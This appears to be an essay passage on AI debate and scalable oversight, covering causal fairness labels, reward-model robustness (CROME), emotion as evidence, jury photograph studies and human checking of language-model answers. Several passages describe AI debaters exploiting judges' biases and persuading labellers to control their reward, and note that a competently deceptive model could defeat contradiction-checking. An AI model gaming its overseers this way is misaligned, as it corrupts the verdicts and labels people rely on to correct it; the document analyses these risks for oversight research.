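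Correct labels are not enough if the graph is wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no test based only on the observed data can determine in general whether the best predictor discriminates in their sense. The proof uses two graphs that produce identical data, though the best predictor discriminates in only one of them. Ruth and Tom posed a similar problem because they gave identical verdicts for different reasons.

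In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) audited eight AI models using 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations. They labelled education and work experience as business necessity, a legal term for job-related criteria that employers may use even if these disadvantage a group. They labelled names and addresses as proxies. They call this "one plausible operationalization". In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) treat address differently. They give zip code as an example of a variable that the protected attribute does not influence, so no causal path from the attribute runs through it.

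Plečko and Bareinboim ask the system designer to write a 0 or a 1 for each path, and expect "societal consensus and legal requirements" to determine the choice in most cases. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) assigns the data scientist the narrower job of measuring how much of a disparity falls outside business necessity. This division of labour makes sense for debate too, because being well placed to measure how far alarm moves a verdict does not qualify psychologists to decide whether it should.

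It is less clear that the law provides labels as simple as a 0 or a 1. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), whose full title includes the charge of "epistemic trespassing" (making claims outside one's expertise) in algorithmic fairness, describes how companies argue for business necessity before regulators and courts. A regulator may ask for evidence that a company's model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value, and a bank that discovers a less discriminatory alternative has to use it. As in *Old Chief*, the label depends on which alternatives are available, and a fixed 0 or 1 cannot express that. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) finds that path-specific methods deal with business necessity only "to a limited extent".

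Effects along acceptable paths may need limits as well. Plečko and Bareinboim note that earlier methods required the effect along a forbidden path to be zero but did not limit the size of the effect along an acceptable path. They propose that an attribute's effect on the prediction along an acceptable path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. In debate, this means an influence should move the verdict only as far as it bears on the answer. The same condition applies to a cue's weight in the lens model.

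*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an intermediate category, weak business necessity, for decisions made by applying a threshold to a score. An acceptable path is allowed to affect the score, but not to contribute to any further disparity that the threshold creates. Debate verdicts also depend on a threshold, so even a small, legitimate influence can decide who wins if it raises a judge's confidence from 49 to 51 per cent.

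### A language model names the causes

AI models are the only candidates fast enough to label every speech during training, and they already do similar work for reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. Like a debate judge, it can learn to favour length or formatting over substance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CROME, that aims to prevent this.

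CROME uses a language model to list the causal attributes of a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model to ignore style, CROME also pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns to treat them as tied. CROME keeps only the new examples that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

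CROME assumes that the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Everything else is spurious by definition, so nobody has to list the superficial features. This is close to the sceptical view that Kilbertus and colleagues describe, but here the exceptions are the causal attributes, which a language model chooses.

Srivastava and colleagues report an average gain of up to 5.4 per cent over RRM, an earlier method for making reward models more robust. They measured the gain on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. They tried three base models, training each in two ways, and the gains varied by type of question.

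| Type of question | Change in accuracy compared with RRM (percentage points) | Improved in |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | +1.1 to +5.5 | 6 of 6 set-ups |
| Chat | −2.2 to +0.4 | 1 of 6 |
| Harder chat | −3.3 to +6.3 | 3 of 6 |
| Safety | +6.5 to +12.4 | 6 of 6 |
| Reasoning | +1.4 to +10.0 | 6 of 6 |

CROME clearly helped with safety and reasoning, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly in five of the six set-ups. Style may be part of what makes a chat answer good, and if so, labelling it spurious would reduce accuracy somewhat. But the falls are small and RRM already scored above 94 per cent on chat, so the falls may be due to chance.

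The choice of language model affected CROME's gain over RRM. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers in the main experiments. When Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model, named the attributes and rewrote the answers instead, the gain in one set-up fell by about half, from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a possible sign that CROME does more than pass on the language model's knowledge, and they may be right. Because Gemma did both jobs, we can't tell whether it chose worse attributes or wrote worse answers.

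Another test used GPT-4 as the judge. Each reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each of 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the picks. It rated CROME's pick higher in 45 per cent of cases and an ordinary reward model's in 22 per cent, with the rest tied. If GPT-4 and Gemini judge answers by similar criteria, part of this result may reflect those shared criteria rather than the quality of the answers.

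A developer might also be able to test human judges with an unrelated question, by showing them two speeches about the drug and asking which better answers a question about a bridge. If the judges consistently chose the longer speech, length would be influencing them for reasons unconnected with the question. The test suits length and jargon better than alarm, because images of liver failure may affect judges less when the question isn't about medicine.

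### Biased labellers and arguments about labels

Any labeller has to make judgments, and these can be biased too. To find those biases, a developer would need a graph of the labeller's thinking, but someone would then have to label that graph, so the problem could repeat indefinitely.

Debaters make the problem worse, because they can gain by persuading the labeller. Suppose a labeller treats alarm as a bias but will hear arguments. A debater gives the vivid speech and adds an argument that alarm is good evidence. The debater scores 0.65 if the labeller agrees and 0.50 if not, so if the argument succeeds with probability p, the expected score is 0.50 + 0.15p. This is higher than the slower speech's 0.58 when p is above about 0.53. A path now runs from the speech through the label to the reward, which gives the debater an incentive to control the label.

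The regress does less harm when labelling is easier than judging. People who don't know whether a drug is safe can still see that a coin toss for speaking order is irrelevant to its safety. But deciding how far a judge should trust a cardiologist whom a debater chose to quote may be as hard for them as deciding whether the drug is safe.

Fixing the labels before the debate removes the path from the speech to the label. It also stops labellers from adjusting a label to get the verdict they want. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives similar advice about fairness, encouraging people to discuss the variables and their roles before considering a metric. But labels written in advance are no less biased than the people who wrote them, and debaters can learn to exploit a mistake that stays the same across debates. Revising the labels between rounds of training restores the path, because what debaters say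 in earlier debates can then influence later labels.

A panel can cancel out mistakes that its members do not share. If five labellers are each independently right about 70 per cent of labels, a majority of them is right about 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose all five are wrong about the same 20 per cent of labels, and each is independently right about 87.5 per cent of the others. Each labeller is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. Adding more labellers with the same shared errors could never raise this above 80 per cent. A panel should therefore include different kinds of labeller, and several AI models trained on similar text may add little more than one would.

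Appeals can correct individual mistakes and make labels more consistent. Before *Old Chief*, at least three federal appeals courts had allowed prosecutors to reject an offer like Old Chief's, while at least four had required trial courts to keep the name of the old crime from the jury, so the same evidence could be treated differently in different parts of the country. In an AI debate, the opposing debater could bring the appeals, since it loses reward when a bias goes uncorrected. But it would have just as much reason to appeal a correct label that hurt its case. Someone also has to decide the final appeal, and that person can be biased too.

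A developer can use questions with known answers to check the labels without relying on anyone's opinion of them. The developer trains debaters under two sets of labels, hides the answers from the judges, and keeps the set that produces more accurate verdicts. If accuracy is the standard, this can expose a bad label even when the labeller was persuasive. But distinguishing 65 per cent accuracy from 70 per cent takes about 1,400 independent verdicts for each set of labels, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with 80 per cent power. Five influences with two possible labels each give 32 sets, and every set needs its own trained debaters. The check is therefore better suited to settling a few disputed labels than to choosing all of them.

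Someone still has to choose the test questions and confirm the answers, so the check depends on other people's judgments. It also cannot establish whether a label is right by the standard of the judge's own endorsement, because a judge may reject an influence that makes verdicts more accurate. Even under the accuracy standard, a label can stop being right as debaters improve. For example, treating alarm as truth-tracking may work well while debaters simply report the deaths in a trial, but fail once they learn to describe the few deaths on a safe drug as vividly as the many on a dangerous one.

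## Emotions that carry evidence

A judge's alarm may come from understanding how much harm a drug does, or from an overdue bill that has nothing to do with the drug. A designer who shared the suspicion of emotion that underlies Rule 403 would mark alarm as a bias in every debate, even when it came from understanding the harm.

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) calls a feeling integral if it comes from considering the thing someone is judging, and incidental if it comes from anything else. In the paper's example, a person eating ice cream in a sunny park sees a photograph of Rokia, a starving seven-year-old, and decides whether to donate. The feelings that Rokia's picture evokes are integral, and the good mood from the sunshine is incidental. People easily mistake a mood for a reaction to whatever they are considering, because a mood isn't about anything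 specific. Anger and fear usually are, so people are more likely to know where those feelings came from.

Labeling incidental feelings as bias and integral feelings as truth-tracking is better than using one label for all emotion, but an integral feeling can still respond to the wrong feature of the thing judged.

### Whether an emotion can be correct

Many philosophers hold that an emotion can fit its object or fail to fit it, much as a belief can be true or false. Fear fits something dangerous, and anger fits a wrong. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits from whether someone ought to feel it. A joke can be funny even if laughing at it would be cruel, and alarm can fit a dangerous drug even if a calmer judge would be easier to work with. Martha Nussbaum goes further and argues that emotions are themselves judgments about the things that matter to a person's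 life. On her view, an alarmed judge thinks that something important is under threat, and may be right or wrong. One difficulty for this view is that a feeling can persist despite a person's considered judgment, as when people fear spiders they know to be harmless.

A judge's alarm can fit a drug without being evidence that the drug is dangerous. If stock photographs cause the alarm and the drug happens to be dangerous, the alarm fits, but it fails the sensitivity standard because the judge would have felt it about a safe drug too.

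Michael Brady gives emotions a more modest role. He argues that an emotion captures our attention and holds it on its object, which leads us to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is apt. An alarmed judge would then go back to the trial data and use it to determine whether the alarm was apt.

Joshua Greene makes the best-known case against trusting certain emotions. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although either act would kill one person to save five. Greene attributes much of the difference to an emotional aversion to harming someone with one's own hands. If this aversion responds to physical contact, and physical contact makes no moral difference, the aversion is not evidence that pushing is wrong. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because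 it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Selim Berker objects that the argument depends on the premise that contact is morally irrelevant, which no psychological experiment can establish.

We can make a similar argument about drugs, where the question of relevance is less contentious. Västfjäll and colleagues describe research in which people reacted strongly to a small chance of a distressing event but hardly more strongly when the chance increased. Alarm about liver failure might therefore be nearly the same whether a drug harms one patient in ten thousand or one in a hundred. If almost every drug harms somebody, judges would feel alarm about safe and unsafe drugs alike. Their alarm would be integral and a response to a real harm, but it would be little help in identifying which drugs are unsafe. Whether alarm behaves this way is an empirical question.

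### Moods with a named cause

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reported the most famous experiments on incidental feeling, a laboratory study with 61 participants and a telephone survey with 84. In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore explained how they ran both.

Experimenters told some students that a small, dark, soundproofed room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told a control group nothing. The students sat in the room and described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Describing a sad event lowered these ratings, but much less among students who had been told that the room made people tense and depressed. After happy events, what students had been told about the room made no such difference.

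For the survey, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned students either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or on rainy days after the winter weather had returned. Students called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than those called on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" As in the laboratory, drawing people's attention to a cause of their mood changed the answers only of those in the worse mood.

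The weather effect has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found almost no effect, and Lucas and Lawless found none among a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original telephone survey had 84 students, divided between two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, or about 14 students per group.

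Schwarz replied to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about mistaking the source of a mood, not about weather, and that the larger surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys' results do not refute the theory that people use moods as information. But if rain doesn't make people less satisfied with their lives, asking about the weather has no effect to remove. The telephone survey therefore gives little support to the idea that a debate judge can discount an irrelevant feeling once someone names its cause, and the laboratory study is small.

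The laboratory study also suggests a danger in that remedy, because an explanation can weaken an emotion's influence whether or not it is true. The students were gloomy because they had just described something sad that really happened to them. That event had some bearing on how well their lives were going, but they discounted the feeling because the experimenters had falsely blamed it on the room. A debater could similarly tell an alarmed judge, "You are only reacting to my opponent's photographs," when the judge is reacting to the deaths.

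Even telling people the true source of their mood may not remove its influence on their judgments. In research that Västfjäll and colleagues review, chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood after learning where it came from. Other people overcorrected, so a good mood made their judgments less favourable.

### Feelings and accurate predictions

If integral feelings carry evidence, people who rely on them should sometimes judge better. The most cited evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks to win money. Two decks pay larger prizes but bring losses so heavy that players who keep choosing them lose money overall. Antonio Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, kept choosing the bad decks. Healthy players began to sweat slightly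 when they were about to choose a bad deck, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. Damasio explained this with "somatic markers", bodily feelings that become attached to the thought of an outcome and lead people to avoid it.

When Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully, those who played well could usually say which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early run, the patients performed about as well as healthy people. The task is therefore weak evidence that feelings carry information that conscious thought lacks. But players did sweat more before choosing the bad decks, which is some evidence that feelings respond to real differences.

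Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012), in *Feeling the Future*, tested people's predictions of real events. In six of their eight studies, they changed how much people trusted their feelings by asking them to recall either two or ten occasions when trusting a feeling had been right. Two are easy to recall, which makes feelings seem reliable, while ten are hard to recall, which makes them seem unreliable. In the other two studies, marked with an asterisk below, they measured how much people already trusted their feelings.

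| Prediction | People in the study | Correct with high trust in feelings | Correct with low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% | 63.9% |
| Ranking of three films by ticket sales | 171 | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol** | 104 | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| College football champion (knowledgeable people only) | 306 | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Local weather in two days | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
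| Local weather in two days* | 116 | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather in two days | 175 | 53.9% | 21.4% |

In the remaining study, people predicted the level of the Dow Jones share index a week ahead. Those with high trust in their feelings missed by 480 points on average, compared with 655 for those with low trust.

These results look more consistent than they are, because many people predicted very few events. Everyone in the first study predicted the same nomination contest between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. If trusting their feelings merely inclined people towards Obama, they would look like better forecasters because he won. Pham and colleagues concede this possibility for that study, in which the difference was also only marginally significant (p < 0.07). The same objection applies to the films, the singing contest and the football match, but less to the weather, which people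 predicted for their own areas.

The limits of the effect are more useful for debate than its size, because debate is meant for questions that judges cannot easily answer. High trust in their feelings did not help people predict the weather two weeks ahead, or in Beijing or Melbourne. Pham and colleagues suggest that feelings summarise what people have learned about their surroundings, often without noticing, and so cannot help where they have learned nothing. Greene similarly thinks that automatic moral reactions are more trustworthy on familiar problems, where evolution, culture or experience has had a chance to correct them. A nurse's unease may therefore be strong evidence about a patient's symptoms but is probably weak evidence about an unfamiliar statistical method.

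### Gruesome photographs in mock trials

*The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) adapted its guardrail case from a real lawsuit. A car left the road and a piece of guardrail severed the driver's leg, so he sued the manufacturer. Both sides agreed on how he had lost his leg, and the mock jurors had to decide whether the company had knowingly made a component too small in order to save money. All 211 read the same medical testimony, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg.

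Disgust at the photograph is integral to the case, because the injury caused the disgust. But it has no bearing on what the company knew. An emotion caused by the case can therefore still bias the verdict, if the verdict concerns a different part of the case.

Jurors who saw the photograph of the leg reported more disgust. Those who felt more disgust agreed more with the driver's arguments, agreed less with the company's, and were more likely to find the company liable. The researchers had chosen arguments unrelated to the injury, so the photograph should not have changed how convincing they were. The photograph had no effect on the damages jurors awarded, although the severity of the injury is relevant to damages.

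Salerno and Phalen interpret these results as a chain from the photograph to disgust, from disgust to the other evidence, and from there to the verdict. Only the first link is experimental, because they assigned the photograph at random but only measured disgust. A juror who already blamed the company may have been more disgusted by what happened to the driver. Anger, fear, sadness and sympathy were also associated with finding the company liable, although the photograph did not significantly increase any of them, which suggests that blame may have influenced the emotions as well. Salerno and Phalen list the verdict question first and the emotion questions last, so if jurors answered in that order, they reported their disgust after choosing a verdict.

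Other photograph experiments give mixed results. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) varied both the photographs and the wording of the testimony. Gruesome photographs made mock jurors angrier, but gruesome wording changed neither their emotions nor the conviction rate. The finding about wording is mildly reassuring for text debates, although the testimony was not optimized to alarm jurors, as a trained debater's arguments might be.

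In a study by Salerno, jurors who saw colour photographs were 1.5 times more likely to convict, but the same photographs in black and white had no such effect (ASU News, *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials*, 2017). Black-and-white photographs show the same wounds, so they seemed to keep the information while reducing the emotion. In the guardrail case, however, colour made no difference to either emotions or verdicts. *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (Bean, 2020) reports two further experiments. In one, prolonged exposure to a photograph increased disgust without changing verdicts, and in the other, photographs led to more guilty verdicts through disgust. A meta-analysis that Salerno and Phalen cite found that photographs favour the prosecution or plaintiff on average, so some effect is likely, though its mechanism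 is uncertain.

Bandes and Salerno (2015) accept that emotional responses to evidence need not be prejudicial, but warn that they can change how people deliberate. Anger at a defendant may make jurors less open to evidence for the defence and more certain of their verdict. In Salerno's colour study, a strong defence case persuaded jurors who had only heard about a murder victim's injuries, but had much less effect on jurors who had seen them. A debate judge could likewise be alarmed for good reason and then fail to listen to the other side.

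### How far alarm should move a verdict

Suppose that half the drugs under debate are unsafe, and that judges feel alarm in 70 per cent of debates about unsafe drugs and 30 per cent of debates about safe ones. In 200 debates, 70 judges will feel alarm about an unsafe drug and 30 about a safe one. A judge who feels alarm should therefore raise the probability that the drug is unsafe from 0.5 to 0.7.

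Suppose that one debater learns to produce alarm in 70 per cent of debates, whether or not the drug is safe. Then 70 judges facing an unsafe drug and 70 facing a safe one will be alarmed, so alarm should leave the odds even. A judge who still takes alarm to mean a 0.7 probability that the drug is unsafe is misled. The middle row of the table shows an intermediate case, in which frightening images alarm half of the judges who would otherwise have stayed calm.

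| What produces the alarm | Alarm when the drug is unsafe | Alarm when it is safe | Correct probability of "unsafe" after alarm | Accuracy of a judge who follows alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's harm | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 70% |
| The drug's harm and frightening images | 85% | 65% | 0.57 | 60% |
| A debater who alarms judges equally about any drug | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 50% |

Alarm moves the judge to 0.7 in all three rows, so no single label for alarm, or for the arrow from alarm to the verdict, could be right in every row. The rows differ in what causes the alarm, so the label belongs on the arrow into alarm. By the standard of accuracy, the arrow from the drug's harm to alarm is truth-tracking, and the arrow from frightening images to alarm is a bias.

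These labels also stay correct as debaters' tactics improve, whereas a label on alarm itself can become wrong. As debaters learn to use images, only the estimate of how much alarm the images cause needs revising.

A judge can give an emotion the wrong weight even when the arrow into it is good. If only one drug in five is unsafe, the alarm in the first row should raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.2 to about 0.37, which is not enough for an "unsafe" verdict. Judges can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a judge has read the report of deaths and correctly moved from even odds to 0.7. If the alarm is only a reaction to that report, it adds no evidence, and a judge who treats it as separate evidence of the same strength will reach 0.84. Brady's account avoids this mistake because it treats alarm as a reason to examine the evidence, not as more evidence.

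The effect that Bandes and Salerno describe, in which emotion changes how a judge weighs other evidence, needs its own label. Suppose an alarmed judge hears evidence that favours "safe" by four to one. The correct odds of "unsafe" are 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, a probability of 0.37. If alarm makes the judge weigh that evidence at only two to one, the probability becomes 0.54 and the verdict changes to "unsafe". The judge was right to feel alarm and gave it the right weight, so a designer has to mark the arrow from alarm to the weighing of other evidence as a bias.

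### Judges who cannot tell what moved them

The deaths and the pictures produce a single feeling of alarm in the judge. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, a central premise of misattribution research is that the affective system cannot distinguish genuine reactions from irrelevant ones. Schwarz and Clore's students blamed a room for feelings it had not caused, and their interviewers did not know that asking about the weather had changed people's answers. Debate makes the problem harder because the images a debater chooses are about the drug. An alarmed judge will correctly report being alarmed about the drug but will be unable to say whether the facts or the pictures caused the alarm.

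This is a serious objection to instructing judges to heed one kind of alarm and ignore the other. It is a weaker objection to the labels, because nobody has to find them by introspection. The rates in the table describe how alarm varies across debates, and an experimenter can estimate them by running debates about drugs whose safety is known and asking judges how alarmed they feel. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the experimenter would need about 24 independent judgments for each kind of drug to distinguish 70 per cent from 30 per cent, and about 73 to distinguish 85 per cent from 65 per cent. The experiment would need many different drugs as well as many judges, since one safe drug and one unsafe drug might differ in other ways that affect alarm.

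An experimenter could separate the two arrows by varying the facts and the images independently. Some judges would read about many deaths and others about few, and half of each group would also see the frightening images. Salerno and Phalen ran half of this design, holding the facts constant and varying the photograph. But a picture may also show the judge how bad an injury is, in which case it may be impossible to measure the two influences separately.

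These average rates are less useful to someone relying on a single verdict. In the middle row of the table, 65 per cent of judges feel alarm about a safe drug, but only 30 per cent would have felt it without the images. So more than half of the alarmed judges are reacting to the images alone, and neither the judges nor the developer can tell which ones.

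## Biases that produce correct verdicts

Some biases repeatedly lead to correct verdicts, whereas a judge who is alarmed only by frightening images is right about a dangerous drug by luck. A bias can make a judge's estimates steadier, offset another bias, or lead the judge to trust a source that is usually right. A judge with such a bias does well on questions with known answers, so the designer has to work out whether that accuracy will last when debaters train against the judge.

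### Bias against variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of an estimate into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

In this formula, bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and noise is what nobody could have predicted.

Suppose judges score how dangerous a drug is, and a score above 0.5 means "unsafe". The correct score for this drug is 0.6. An unbiased judge's scores average 0.6, with a variance of 0.09 between debates. A judge biased towards danger gives scores that average 0.7, with a variance of 0.02. Leaving out noise, the unbiased judge's mean squared error is 0.09, and the biased judge's is 0.1² + 0.02 = 0.03. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

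| Judge | Average score | Variance | Squared error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 63% |
| Bias towards danger | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Bias towards safety | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 50% |

The two biased judges have the same squared error, but one is nearly always right about this drug and the other is right only about half the time. For a safe drug with a correct score of 0.4, their accuracies are swapped. If half the drugs are of each type, either biased judge is right 71 per cent of the time, still better than the unbiased judge's 63 per cent. But a debater who could choose the drugs would choose the ones that the judge gets wrong half the time.

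The advantage of the biased judge also depends on how many verdicts we combine. Averaging reduces variance but not bias, so the two types of judge have equal error in panels of seven independent judges, and the unbiased judges do better in larger panels. Training resembles a very large panel because a debater learns from thousands of verdicts. A bias that improves a single verdict can therefore be harmful in training.

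Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people often gain from this trade-off by using heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the information. To illustrate, they took 30 noisy observations from an invented temperature pattern that follows a cubic curve, then fitted curves of varying flexibility. A quadratic curve is biased because it can't match a cubic one, but it predicted new temperatures better than a tenth-degree curve. The tenth-degree curve could match the true pattern, but it also bent to fit the noise.

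Take-the-best is a heuristic for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has more dropouts. It checks cues in order of validity (how often a cue points to the right answer when it favours one side) and stops at the first cue that favours one side. Across 20 datasets, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and multiple regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the existing data better, but take-the-best predicted new data better.

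These results do not show that a typical bias in a debate judge is helpful. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more elaborate version in two artificial environments. Take-the-best was more accurate in one and less accurate in the other, and variance explained almost all of the difference in both. They conclude that a heuristic's accuracy always depends on its environment. Defending a judge's reliance on length would therefore require showing that it reduces error from variance by more than it adds error from bias in the debates where the developer will use that judge.

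### The recognition heuristic

Under the simplest of these rules, a person who has heard of only one of two things should infer that it has the higher value on whatever they are judging (restated in Castela, Kellen and colleagues, 2014, *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*). For example, someone who has heard of Milan but not of Modena infers that Milan has more inhabitants (*Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*). The person's ignorance is informative because people are more likely to have heard of a large city than a small one.

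Gigerenzer and Brighton report that recognition predicted the Wimbledon tennis matches of 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did. Its validity depends heavily on the question. It is 0.86 for the population of Swiss cities but only 0.51, hardly better than chance, for their distance from the centre of the country. In a study by Pohl, 89 per cent of participants relied on recognition when judging population and 54 per cent when judging distance, so people seem to adjust at least partly to the question.

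Critics dispute how often people ignore everything else they know. Richter and Späth taught German participants which American cities had international airports, which are a good sign of a large population. Participants still chose a recognised city without an airport over an unrecognised city 82 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 98 per cent in the other conditions. Richter and Späth took the drop as evidence that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton replied that averages hide individual differences. In their reanalysis, most participants followed recognition almost without exception, and nine did so in all 32 choices. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) rejects their arguments and reanalysis as conceptually and methodologically problematic.

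It may be impossible to tell from the choices alone whether a participant who picked the recognised city 32 times ignored the missing airport or considered it and found it too weak to matter. The difference matters in a debate because an opponent can change a judge's mind with other evidence only if the judge weighs it.

### Biases that cancel

A judge can also be right because two mistakes offset each other. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.6 that a drug is unsafe, and the judge rules "unsafe" above 0.5. Frightening images add 0.15 to the judge's probability, and loyalty to the drug's maker subtracts 0.15, leaving it at 0.6.

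| Biases that someone corrects | Judge's probability of "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.60 | unsafe |
| images only | 0.45 | safe |
| loyalty only | 0.75 | unsafe |
| both | 0.60 | unsafe |

Correcting only the effect of the images flips the verdict to one the evidence doesn't support. Correcting only the loyalty preserves the verdict but makes the judge overconfident.

This makes it risky to test labels one at a time. A developer who removed the effect of the images would see the judge get worse and might conclude that the images were helping. Removing the loyalty would also move the judge's probability further from 0.6, so the developer might decide to keep both biases. Only removing both together would show that the judge does just as well with neither. Five influences make ten pairs to test, and three or more biases can also cancel.

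A debater can also easily upset the balance by choosing different images, since the judge's loyalty was there before the debate. If worse images add 0.30 instead of 0.15, the judge assigns 0.55 to a drug with a warranted probability of 0.4 and wrongly rules it unsafe.

The other debater can exploit the same judge without saying anything false. It can point out that the images are frightening but prove nothing, and not mention the judge's loyalty. If the judge takes this advice, the judge's probability falls to 0.45 and the side arguing "safe" wins, so removing a real bias makes the verdict worse. A designer who marks the images as delicate but forgets the loyalty causes the same error, because the path-specific objective then scores the debate as if the judge's probability were 0.45.

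### People who check a model that is usually right

A judge who knows little about a subject may do best to accept the answer of someone who knows more. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked a language model's answers and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people conversing with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that skilful questioning contributed to this result. On factual questions, however, people exchanged more messages with the model before wrong answers (5.6 on average) than before right ones (4.5), and they did best when they didn't consult it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and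 deferred to the model when they didn't. Hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the data don't show that questioning did any harm. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, conversing with the model offers no protection on questions the model can answer and the person can't, which are the ones where developers want oversight.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects that few people know. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the people also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, which amounts to a one-round debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025),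 a longer version of the same paper, gives the full results.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The arguments gave no significant overall advantage (p = 0.43 for the difference in improvement). But on the questions where the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment, though they note that a 2024 study of AI judges by Kenton and others found a similar pattern. People who had read both arguments also leaned less towards the model's answer, and their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better). Doubting the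 model helps when it is wrong, which was the case on only a quarter of the questions.

In 72 cases, a person gave the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. Each person had one such question, so people overcame the model's mistakes about 38 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82 per cent of the other questions. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently, or one whose false beliefs were consistent.

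The main experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelance workers each judging 48 questions over several weeks. They saw a long answer from GPT-4, which was right on three quarters of the questions, and then did about 20 minutes of research online. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. This help made no significant difference, as accuracy was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it (p = 0.19). The help may have been poor, since experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

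After their research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They add that their null results apply to these simple protocols and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debate.

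### Whether deference was a bias

Leaning towards GPT-4 was reasonable in itself. A person who knows only that a source is right three times in four should give its answer a probability of 0.75. Doing their own research might not change which answer they should pick. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73 per cent of the time. If research and the model make independent mistakes, and neither shows when it is likely to be wrong, the model is slightly more likely to be right when the two disagree. An ideal reasoner would then always follow the model and score 75 per cent, which is close to the participants' 73 and 74 per cent.

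People can do better if they recognise when their own research is unusually good. Two of the ten unassisted people scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answers. But two others scored 50 and 58 per cent, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered anyone's score.

The rise in confidence is better evidence of a bias. For someone who weighs evidence correctly, the expected log likelihood ratio in favour of a false answer is zero or negative. When the model was wrong, such a person's log-odds for its answer should therefore, on average, stay the same or fall during the research, but the participants' log-odds rose.

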